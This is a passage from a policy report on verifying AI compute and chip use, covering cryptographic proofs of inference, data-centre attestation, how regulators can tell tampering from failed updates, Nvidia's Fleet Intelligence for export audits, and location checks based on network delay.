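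Most of those calculations are large sums of products. A method called sumcheck lets the operator prove the value of a sum with 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms (2³⁰) takes 30 rounds. In each round the verifier chooses a random number and the operator answers with a simple polynomial. An operator that lied about the total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer, because it can't predict the random numbers.

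Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking one. Asokan cites 2024 papers in which it took about 13 minutes to prove one use of a language model and about 15 minutes to prove each step of training. By late 2026, researchers had made proofs of model use much faster. Anthropic released a system called FlashProve in November, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes another. Researchers have also made some progress on proofs of training, including *zkLLMPoT* (2026) and VeriLoRA, a system for fine-tuning that Xia and colleagues review.

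| System | What it proves | Reported speed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Output from a 400-billion-parameter model | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 | At most 1,024 tokens of context |
| Sable | Output from a 32-billion-parameter model | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | Not zero-knowledge |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step on a model with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | About 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
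| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's performance on inputs the auditor chose | 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Doesn't prove each training step |

An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the model that FlashProve uses, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve averages about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it works in batches, but it uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing the text normally. Proving every response would therefore take at least 72 extra GPUs for each one serving customers, while proving one request in 1,000 would add only about 7–9% to GPU time. The regulator would have to choose which requests to check after the operator had committed to its answers. Otherwise, the operator could use the approved model only for the requests it knew would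 be checked.

Anthropic suggests that FlashProve could help regulators who allow only approved models, but its proofs are limited. Solberg notes that a proof checks only a single token by default, and doesn't check the random sampling that most chatbots use to choose words. The proof also covers a version of the model converted to whole-number arithmetic, which can give different answers from the original. Even valid proofs for every sampled request would not show whether a forbidden model is running on another machine.

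Sable covers whole replies, including random sampling. But Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's parameters, so he recommends the current version only for open-weight models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the operator can commit to a full record of a computation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an older zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds to prove one. But this protocol too reveals part of the model, because the verifier receives some of its parameters and internal values.

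Proofs are much less useful for checking limits on training computation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that rules increasingly single out models by the amount of computation used to train them, yet regulators rely on developers to report it. At VeriLoRA's best speed, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take about 14 days on one GPU, and training a large model from scratch takes far more computation than fine-tuning. The zkLLMPoT approach needs little computation because the amount doesn't depend on the number of training steps. For the same reason, a developer could get a valid certificate for a model that broke a compute limit.

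Boot evidence should be much easier to handle, since it consists of a few signatures and hashes. An operator could prove that a server's signed measurement was on an approved list without revealing the server's firmware version. The regulator would still have to trust the chip's maker, because the proof would rely on the chip's signature.

### Reading the values on site

Inspectors could also read the raw measurements inside the data centre. They would bring their own computer, send a nonce to each server, and compare the signed replies with the operator's reference list. The computer would stay in the building, and the inspectors would leave with only the result.

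Inspectors could check a random sample of servers instead of every one. If 1% of a large cluster's servers were running forbidden software when the inspectors arrived, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At five minutes per server, checking the sample would take 25 hours of work. The result would apply only to that visit, and the operator might reinstall the declared software beforehand if it knew the inspectors were coming.

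Signatures would also make the visit harder to fake. US prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). An inspector who only counts servers might miss a replica. If the inspector also asked each server to sign a nonce with its registered chip's key, an empty case would fail the check.

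The operator would object mainly to the inspectors, who could remember or photograph far more than the result. It would also worry about what the inspectors' computer might record or transmit. The regulator would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with that computer between visits.

### Confidential mode turns off useful meters

The protections that keep a customer's data private block some readings that a regulator might want, such as those from GPU performance counters, which record how the chip's hardware behaves while a program runs. With these readings, a regulator could estimate how much computation a cluster has done and compare it with the declared work.

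Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud state that Hopper GPUs, including the H100, disable all these counters in confidential mode. An observer could otherwise use them to infer what a customer's program was doing. According to ACM Queue, the hardware enforces this restriction. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the newer Blackwell chips have it too.

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. The reason for disabling the counters also applies to Rubin, so Nvidia may well keep them off, but a regulator should confirm whether they are on or off before relying on either.

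Nvidia offers a developer mode with the counters on. Nvidia's accounts differ on how much protection remains in this mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the encrypted connections still work, whereas Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the confidential-computing protections as off. The GPU's evidence records which mode it is in, so an operator can't claim it is in the other. Changing modes requires a reset that wipes the GPU's memory, so a regulator couldn't turn the counters on briefly in the middle of a training run.

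Developer mode wouldn't fully solve the regulator's problem, because counter readings aren't among the items that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list in the H100's signed evidence. The operator's software would presumably collect the readings, so a dishonest operator could change them. A better design might have the chip sign a single daily total, which would reveal much less about a customer's program than a live reading, but Nvidia would have to build this feature.

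Requiring confidential mode would also slow the cluster down. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services and so has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown, found that it reduced training speed on Blackwell by 18% to 32%. At that rate, a 10,000-GPU cluster would lose the output of 1,800 to 3,200 GPUs. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but that is a best case and may not apply to training.

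### The fear that the verifier will spy

Operators and states also have to consider how a verifier might use its access. In 2025, China's top cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether location-checking features could give the US a backdoor into secure systems. Nvidia firmly denied it, as TRT World reports. The company later said that its GPUs contain no remote off-switch or physical tracker, according to Exame.

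Nvidia can't easily prove to a Chinese customer that its firmware has no backdoor. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list encrypted firmware among the security features of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. Encryption makes the firmware harder for attackers to study, but it also stops the customer from reading the code to look for a backdoor. The customer has to take Nvidia's word, much as a regulator has to take an operator's word that it has declared every machine.

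According to TRT World, security specialists say engineers can build location checks without exposing customers' data. That may reassure companies more than states. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, which future treaties may have to cover. A government that intended to comply could then still refuse an inspection to protect its secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political challenge for some agreements.

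A state that fears spying would probably reject a verdict that required its chips to contact a foreign company's servers. It might accept a proof more readily, because it could produce the proof on its own machines and decide when to send it. Anthropic has published FlashProve's code, so the state could inspect that too. However, FlashProve hides a model's parameters but not its architecture. Infobae also reports that Anthropic warned that the time it takes to produce a proof could leak information about the parameters.

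## How would a regulator tell a violation from a failed software update?

Even a regulator that saw every raw measurement would have to work out why some didn't match the expected values, because a forbidden program and a failed update can both produce an unexpected hash.

In *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system*, Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer (2021) call software updates one of the main obstacles to using this technology in practice. A security patch changes the hashes of the files it replaces, and a remote verifier can't tell whether an update or an attacker changed them. In *PRA-TLS*, Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by Ruffin and colleagues on Keylime, an open-source tool that keeps checking machines after they boot. In those experiments, unexpected operating-system updates made legitimate machines fail its checks.

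A cloud operator can check an attestation failure against its own rollouts and repair tickets, and compare the server with others of the same model. Google can attribute most of its failures to rollout bugs because it runs the rollouts.

A regulator sees only that a server's software doesn't match the expected version. It can ask for the update schedule and the repair ticket, but both come from the company under suspicion, and a company that was cheating carefully would have prepared a ticket in advance.

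### How many alarms would be real

In a hypothetical example, a regulator checks 100,000 accelerators every day. The operator has tampered with 20 of them, and each check has a 90% chance of catching a tampered one. Accelerators that haven't been tampered with occasionally fail the check too, because of bugs, faulty parts or late updates.

| | Ordinary day | Day of a bad rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of honest accelerators | 0.1% | 1% |
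| False alarms | About 100 | About 1,000 |
| Real alarms | 18 | 18 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 1.8% |

If *p* is the share of accelerators that the operator has tampered with, *d* is the chance of catching each one, and *f* is the failure rate of honest ones, the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is 0.0002, so untampered accelerators outnumber tampered ones by about 5,000 to 1, and even a very low failure rate among them produces most of the alarms. Detecting all 20 tampered accelerators would raise the share of alarms caused by tampering on an ordinary day only from 15% to 17%, whereas halving the failures among untampered accelerators would raise it to 26%.

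Repeating the check helps if failures in untampered accelerators are random. About 16 of the 18 tampered accelerators would fail a second time, but probably none of the 100 untampered ones would, so nearly every remaining alarm would be real. But an accelerator with a botched update keeps failing until somebody fixes it. If all 100 untampered accelerators had failed for this reason, the second check would leave about 116 alarms, of which 14% would be real.

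The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has the same problem with its measurements. According to its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error. This also applies to missed violations. If the operator has found a way to tamper with two accelerators that the measurements don't cover, daily checks will miss both every day.

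### What a mistake costs

An operator can act on a single mismatch because a false alarm means only reinstalling the software and losing a few minutes of computing. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test in which researchers ran an unapproved script on a server, and Keylime cut the server off from the others in about three seconds.

A regulator has to choose whether to open an inquiry, accuse the operator or let the matter pass. A false accusation could stop legitimate work and make the next accusation less credible. Letting the matter pass does little harm unless there was a violation. An inquiry has to start quickly, because reinstalling the software to fix a failed update can also erase evidence of a violation.

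If each alarm took an inspector two hours, the 118 alarms on an ordinary day would occupy about 30 inspectors full-time, and a bad rollout would require about 250. At that ordinary rate, this one cluster would produce 3,000 alarms in under four weeks, while the IAEA carried out just over 3,000 verification activities in the field in all of 2024, at more than 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

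The regulator could instead investigate only when the daily total is unusually high. The IAEA treats its accounting data similarly. Before running a statistical test, it chooses an acceptable probability of a false alarm, generally small, such as 1%, to limit how many false leads it must investigate.

Suppose the regulator does the same and acts on any day with more than 124 failures. If honest failures were independent, an honest operator would exceed that limit on about 1% of days and an operator with 20 tampered accelerators on about one day in four, so the rule would work fairly well.

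But software failures come in batches, and one bad rollout would put an honest operator almost 900 over the limit. To avoid punishing honest operators, the regulator might raise the limit to 1,100. On an ordinary day, a dishonest operator could then tamper with about 1,100 accelerators and would probably stay within the limit or exceed it only slightly. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, those accelerators could reach the draft MIRI treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under 11 days. The operator could also release a faulty update on purpose to hide its real violations among false alarms.

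### How nuclear inspectors treat an unclear reading

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with cheats who disguise violations as ordinary error. They compare the material recorded in a facility's books with what they can measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for" (MUF). Because no measurement is exact, some difference is normal, and an operator could steal an amount small enough to look like measurement error. The operator could also adjust the difference with false entries for waste or losses, which the IAEA glossary calls "MUF tuners". A data centre operator could use false repair tickets in the same way.

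The IAEA doesn't treat a broken seal or a gap in camera footage as proof of theft. Inspectors measure the material to find out whether any is missing, and can isolate unverified material until they have done so. If the uranium is all there, a technician may have broken the seal by accident.

When records disagree with each other or with what inspectors observe, the IAEA calls this a discrepancy and looks for an innocent explanation. Questions that follow-up doesn't resolve can be treated as possible anomalies, as can refused access and evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* explains that the agency has to address such matters before it draws its yearly conclusion about a country. An AI regulator could likewise record a failure as unresolved and withhold a clean report, without having to accuse anyone.

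But unresolved questions can last for years. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024), the agency identified questions in 2019 about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities at four locations in Iran. It was still dealing with questions from 2019 in March 2025 (IAEA, 2025). An AI developer could finish many training runs in that time.

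When a seal breaks, IAEA inspectors can resolve doubts by measuring the uranium, but an AI regulator can't go back and measure yesterday's computation unless something recorded it. The regulator could require the operator to leave a failed machine untouched until an inspector has copied its memory and storage. If each inspection took five days to arrange, the 100 accidental failures a day would keep about 500 accelerators idle. That is only 0.5% of the cluster, but a bad rollout would idle another 1,000.

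### Announcing changes in advance

The operator could make honest failures easier to recognise by announcing its updates and repairs. Before each rollout, it would send the regulator the new reference values, the list of machines and the start time. If these notices explained 90 of the 100 honest failures on an ordinary day and none of the 18 caused by violations, the regulator would have 28 failures left to investigate, of which 64% would be violations.

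However, a dishonest operator could also write notices for its tampered machines. The IAEA makes routine declarations easier to check by having some facilities report their activities to a secure electronic mailbox almost as they happen, and by sending inspectors at random on short notice. If a data-centre operator had to file its repair notices before knowing which ones an inspector would check, it would risk getting caught with each false notice.

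Operators can't predict every change. Ozga and colleagues explain that it's hard to list all the valid measurements before an update, because software packages depend on each other, installation order can affect the configuration, and security patches arrive unpredictably. A company that installs one standard image on thousands of AI servers should find this easier, but it will still need emergency patches. The regulator could allow these patches immediately and require a report soon afterwards. Countries already send the IAEA special reports after unexpected changes to seals or cameras.

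A tamper-resistant log would stop the operator from making up an update afterwards to explain a failure. Red Hat's *Keylime’s durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023) describes how Keylime can record attestation policies over time in such a log, so that nobody can later deny having issued one. A regulator could look up which policy applied when a server failed. The log would prove when the operator announced a change, but not that the change was legal or caused the failure.

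Ozga and colleagues propose using signatures to prevent many false alarms. Under their scheme, a verifier accepts files signed by a trusted organisation, so it doesn't need a new list of hashes for every update. Installation scripts can still change a computer's settings in unexpected ways, so the researchers built a service that rewrites packages to make the results predictable. It supported 99.76% of the packages in Alpine Linux's main and community repositories. But the scheme assumes the people who write and package the software are honest. A regulator might accept that assumption for a public Linux distribution, but not for training software that the operator writes and signs itself.

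The regulator could require independent approval of the operator's reference values. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for a confidential AI service, in which both parties separately approve each new version before the new machine receives its key. The end of the old version's permission would be coordinated with any requests still in progress. If the regulator were one of the parties, the operator couldn't make a forbidden program count as correct just by adding its hash to the policy.

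Approval of an update would only be as reliable as the review behind it, and the operator may be withholding information the reviewer needs. Requiring approval would also delay security fixes. A three-day review would leave a known flaw on every server for three more days. Exempting urgent patches would let honest operators fix flaws sooner, but it would also give dishonest ones a reason to call every change urgent.

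### Inspectors on site and rules about patterns

Resident inspectors could get some of the context that a cloud operator has. They could watch a rollout, find the technician named on a ticket, and copy a server's disk before anyone reinstalled its software. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors might be needed intensively at first, and later for hardware changes, random checks and challenge inspections. That schedule could work for hardware, but software can change every day.

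Visiting inspectors might arrive too late to find the evidence, because an operator can reinstall a server's software in minutes. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for one type of access, or two hours if inspectors are already visiting the site, and less in exceptional cases. The regulator would therefore need inspectors in the building, or equipment that automatically preserved the evidence when a check failed.

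Rules based on patterns of failure would need fewer inspectors. After a bad rollout, many machines fail at about the same time and report similar measurements. A group of failures is more suspicious if it begins without an announced update, or if the machines have nothing in common except the job they were running.

Graded verdicts would help a regulator tell a violation from a failed update. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes verdicts of pass, alert or fail, with separate results for a machine's hardware and firmware, its installed software and its behaviour while running. A regulator could issue an alert for a server that still had last week's approved kernel and a fail for one with an unknown kernel. The alert would become a fail if the operator missed a deadline to install the update.

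The regulator could also wait to open an inquiry until an accelerator had failed on three days in a month. If honest failures were independent, with a 0.1% chance each day, fewer than one honest accelerator in the 100,000 would fail that often in a typical month. A tampered one with a 90% chance of failing each day would usually fail three times within four days. The regulator would have to count each unrepaired fault as one failure, or honest machines awaiting repair would trigger inquiries too.

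A cheating operator that knew the rule could move its forbidden work to another accelerator after two failures. To keep that work running on 20 accelerators, it would have to tamper with about 270 over a month. That would leave more evidence for random inspections to find, but each accelerator would have only a few failures, which the operator could blame on a bug.

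## What happens when an operator's monitoring tool is used for government audits?

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool helps data centres look after their GPUs by spotting overheating, failing memory and idle chips. In late 2026, Nvidia decided that some customers must also use it to show US export officials which chips they have and where those chips are. Nvidia designed the tool for operators who want accurate information about their own machines, but it now also has to work when an operator may want to hide that information.

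Nvidia described the software as opt-in and customer-installed when it announced it in December 2025, and made it generally available at no charge in May 2026. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

Enrolment was optional at first, but in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. In a statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance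 programs*, Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to prove which chips they have, and where, during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

Nvidia hasn't given a start date or said how audits will verify location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also hasn't disclosed its enforcement procedures or the penalties for refusing. For now, outsiders can judge the audits only by how the tool works for ordinary customers.

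### From the GPU to a pass or fail

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent can collect data about the machine but can't change its configuration. Once a day, or on demand, it gets signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the GPU's firmware, and returns a pass or fail. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download it in a report.

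| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Choosing which servers to enrol | The operator |
| Running the agent | The operator |
| Signing the measurements | The GPU, with a key that Nvidia certified |
| Supplying the reference values | Nvidia |
| Deciding pass or fail | Nvidia |
| Producing a report on the fleet | The operator |

BIS controls none of these steps. Nvidia says that customers do the verifying, which suggests that BIS would see only what the operator chose to show it. But TechRadar describes Nvidia as verifying the chips during inspections. Verification by Nvidia would be considerably stronger, because the operator couldn't edit the results before BIS saw them.

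Fleet Intelligence attests only Nvidia's two newest GPU generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor the health of a Hopper GPU, such as an H100, but doesn't attest it. Nvidia could perhaps add Hopper later, since those chips are capable of attestation and its *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process as identical for Hopper and Blackwell. The gap matters to export officials because smugglers trade in Hopper chips too. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites New York Times reporting that vendors at a market in Shenzhen have openly sold H100s.

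Fleet Intelligence also appears not to attest confidential machines. According to Nvidia's *DEB Installation* guide, its attestation "applies to non-CC mode systems", meaning GPUs outside confidential-computing mode. A customer who rents a confidential machine can still attest its GPU through Nvidia's usual process, but the evidence goes to the customer, not to an export auditor. Aarne and Gloria Z hope that commercial demand for confidential computing will give regulators equipment to build on. If auditors relied on Fleet Intelligence, however, that demand would reduce the number of GPUs they could check.

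### What a fast reply proves

Attestation doesn't show where a GPU is. Nvidia's software estimates location separately, from GPU telemetry and network delay, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, Infobae reports.

In a delay-based check, a trusted server (called a landmark) at a known location times a signed reply from the chip. GPS wouldn't be a good substitute, because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

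Suppose a neocloud has a licence to keep a GPU in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore gets the GPU's reply in 4 milliseconds. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the GPU is at most 600 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds even over a straight link. The reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but it doesn't prove that the GPU is in Johor, because Singapore and part of Sumatra are also within 600 kilometres.

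Each millisecond of delay from the network or the chip's signing process adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance. Landmark servers therefore have to be close to the chips, especially near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply in roughly a millisecond to show that a chip was still in Vietnam. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A demonstration with H100s used servers rented from Google's cloud, so the real cost could be lower.

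The landmark has to time the GPU's signed reply. If a smuggler moved the GPU to Shenzhen, a server left behind in Johor could fetch signed evidence from it over the internet and forward it to Nvidia. The daily attestation would still pass, because the signature would be genuine and the check has no tight deadline. If Nvidia measured the delay to the server in a separate test, the GPU would seem to be in Johor. Timing the GPU's signed reply would reveal the move, because the request would have to travel to Shenzhen and back. Nvidia hasn't explained how its delay measurements relate to the signatures, so BIS would need to find out before relying on a location.

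### Why a neocloud would cooperate

Google can trust its checks partly because it wants accurate results and can withhold work from any server that fails. An honest neocloud also wants accurate information about its GPUs, and it has a second reason to cooperate because it wants to buy more of them. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would certainly adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approved for chips.

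Nvidia can apply pressure by refusing new orders. Tom's Hardware reports that it has removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers. That would worry any business that expects to need next year's chips, but not a company whose only purpose was to divert one large shipment. Fleet Intelligence can't disable the GPUs that such a company already has.

BIS has legal powers that Nvidia lacks. US export controls apply to a GPU for as long as it exists, and even non-US data centres may be liable for restricted chips in their buildings (Robson, 2025, *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*). An operator within reach of US authorities would therefore be taking a legal risk if it falsified its Fleet Intelligence data, whatever penalties Nvidia chose.

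Nvidia has conflicting interests. It earns money from the companies it would be checking, and in October 2026 it described the diversion found so far as "insignificant", in a statement Infobae relays from MIT Technology Review. But it could lose permission to export if there are more smuggling scandals, so it has a strong reason to take the checks seriously.

### Chips that Nvidia sold but can't see

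Google starts its checks from its own record of which servers exist, whereas Fleet Intelligence starts from the servers that an operator adds. According to Nvidia's *Inventory* guide, the operator enrols each server with a token and tells the agent which "compute zone" and "node group" it belongs to. These labels help organise a fleet, but an auditor shouldn't treat them as evidence of location, because an operator can label a server "Johor" wherever it is.

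An older version of the tool let users limit a report to one zone, one group or machines with a certain tag, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. An operator could therefore leave servers out of a report without falsifying anything in it. BIS could avoid this by getting the full list of servers directly from Nvidia, though Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

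Finding GPUs that an operator never enrolled would require comparing the list of enrolled GPUs with sales records. Those records may be spread across several companies, because server makers buy Nvidia's chips and sell finished machines. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that Bloomberg found servers with Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and that the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed originally shipping them to a customer in Malaysia. Nvidia would have needed Gigabyte's records as well as its own to notice that those GPUs were missing. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports.

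Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's count, which includes other makers' chips. The share will grow as neoclouds comply, but many buyers aren't neoclouds. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia, which imports the GPUs legally, relabels them and ships them to China. A distributor that never switches the chips on has no servers to install a monitoring agent on. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that purchases for research projects were another route.

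### Inspections after delivery

A cloud also controls the building that houses its servers, whereas neither Nvidia nor BIS controls the neocloud's building. The neocloud's administrators have full control of the servers and can remove the agent with one command. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are still there.

Inspection visits alone haven't always worked. US prosecutors accuse people associated with Super Micro, a server maker, of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Tom's Hardware reports that the alleged scheme used false paperwork and dummy servers, and that the smugglers shipped the real machines onward after inspections.

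Visits and daily attestation could strengthen each other. During a visit, inspectors could expose any dummy servers by asking each GPU for a signed reply. After they left, the daily checks would make it harder to ship a real server to China, because its GPUs would either stop replying or need somebody to forward their replies. This could be a real improvement on visits alone for a customer with Blackwell chips, but it wouldn't help with Hopper chips until Nvidia extended attestation to them.

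### What BIS learns from a pass

Google sees its servers' raw measurements and knows what each one should be. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia supplies the reference values and issues the verdict. From a pass, BIS would learn that a genuine GPU had approved firmware, but not which operating system the server used or what the GPU was computing. That is acceptable for export control, where officials mainly want to know which chip responded.

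BIS would still depend on Nvidia if it ran its own verifier because, as Intel explains, even a local verifier gets its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia's service.

The unsigned data is a bigger problem. Nvidia describes the GPU as signing its attestation measurements, but the agent also reports power use, temperature, utilisation and errors, and all of this passes through the operator's server. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but a dishonest operator could modify that code to send false readings. Unless Nvidia can show that its service would detect an altered agent, an auditor should give these readings no more weight than a written statement from the operator.

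### When a GPU stops reporting

Google can often explain a failed check from its own repair and update records, but BIS would have to work out remotely why a GPU had stopped reporting. The GPU might have broken down, lost its connection during an update, or been shipped out of the country. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* guide, some checks can fail or report a degraded state when the agent loses access to the GPU or to other Nvidia software, and sending data to a remote service is optional.

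The monitoring data could help auditors tell broken GPUs from smuggled ones, at least if the smuggler is careless. The monitoring agent records memory errors and other signs of failing hardware. If a GPU produces more and more errors for weeks and then stops reporting, it has probably broken. If 50 healthy GPUs in neighbouring servers stop reporting on the same afternoon, somebody has probably switched them off or moved them.

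Moving GPUs can be legal. In April 2026, Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud provider, as Tom's Hardware reports. That is enough to power about 50,000 H100s, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate of power use. A tenant that loses its data centre may have to switch off thousands of GPUs and move them to another one, and at first the readings would look the same as those from smuggling. BIS could require notice of the move and set a deadline for the GPUs to reply from the new address. Inspectors would then only have to look for the GPUs that missed the deadline.

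### Who is using the chip

A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia without moving it, so the GPU would pass every location check. BIS issued rules in November 2026 to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around US restrictions. The rules took effect on 19 November, according to TecnoAndroid. They include a licence requirement for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

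Nvidia says it is applying the remote-access rules worldwide, and it has asked Congress to give them an explicit basis in law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. Nvidia has also told neoclouds to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business.

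Fleet Intelligence offers little help in enforcing any of this, because its agent collects data about machines, and a busy GPU looks much the same whoever is paying for it. BIS would have to examine contracts, payments and customers' ownership instead. These checks also burden honest businesses. Rudometkin told Martin that Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". Tom's Hardware reports that the new rules led Nvidia to stop shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand.

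### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could drop its Fleet Intelligence requirement at any time, but the Chip Security Act would require location checks by law. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require these checks on advanced chips before export, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate", according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports.

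By November the Senate had put the Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed it with lawmakers but hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final bill, Eastland reports. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century.

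The Act wouldn't necessarily require a tool like Fleet Intelligence. According to Infobae, companies could also comply through site inspections or sworn statements about where their chips are. A sworn statement gives prosecutors something to use against an operator who lies, but it adds no evidence to the operator's word until somebody checks it. Infobae reports that MIT Technology Review considers location signals the hardest of the three options to evade. It also reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest.

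In a July 2025 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another industry group, called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full feasibility review before any legislation. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the requirements were untested and might be infeasible. Some critics have doubted the 180-day deadline, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Supporters reply that the chips don't need a redesign. Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimates that the firmware update could take as little as six months and cost less than a million dollars.

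Nvidia's offer of Fleet Intelligence for government audits weakens the claim that such checks are infeasible, because the tool would be useless to BIS if it couldn't identify a cooperative customer's chips and roughly locate them. The claim that the checks are untested is harder to dismiss. Operators joined voluntarily until November 2026, so the 100,000 GPUs already enrolled show that the software works at scale for companies that want it to work, but provide almost no evidence about companies that don't.

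Industry critics also worry that some foreign customers may see tracked American chips as a security risk and turn to Huawei. Huawei is still far behind in quality and scale, according to Transformer, so few buyers could switch without giving up a lot of performance. The worry will become more serious if Chinese chips improve.

### What an imperfect check costs a smuggler

Enforcement can reduce smuggling without stopping it. In June 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported that a crackdown on smugglers had driven the grey-market price in China of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips to roughly $1 million, nearly double the US list price. A Chinese buyer with $100 million could buy about 100 servers at that price, compared with nearly 200 at the list price.

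The price rose months before Nvidia imposed its requirement on neoclouds, so the increase was due to prosecutions and raids, and perhaps also to strong demand. But Fleet Intelligence could plausibly raise smugglers' costs further. A neocloud that wanted to divert Blackwell GPUs would have to keep them off its list, forward their replies from abroad, or invent reasons why they weren't responding. Each option takes work and creates records or witnesses that investigators could find. A landmark network at the top of IAPS's estimate would cost about as much each year as a dozen smuggled B300 servers.

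Some smugglers would respond by switching to Hopper chips or to buyers that aren't neoclouds. Others might try to defeat the checks, and a premium of almost half a million dollars a server would help pay for the attempt. BIS could still benefit from a tool that only honest companies use properly. The agency has very few staff for the number of companies it oversees, and it could send them to sites whose GPUs had stopped reporting and to buyers that had never enrolled any.

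## Which designs supply what attestation lacks?

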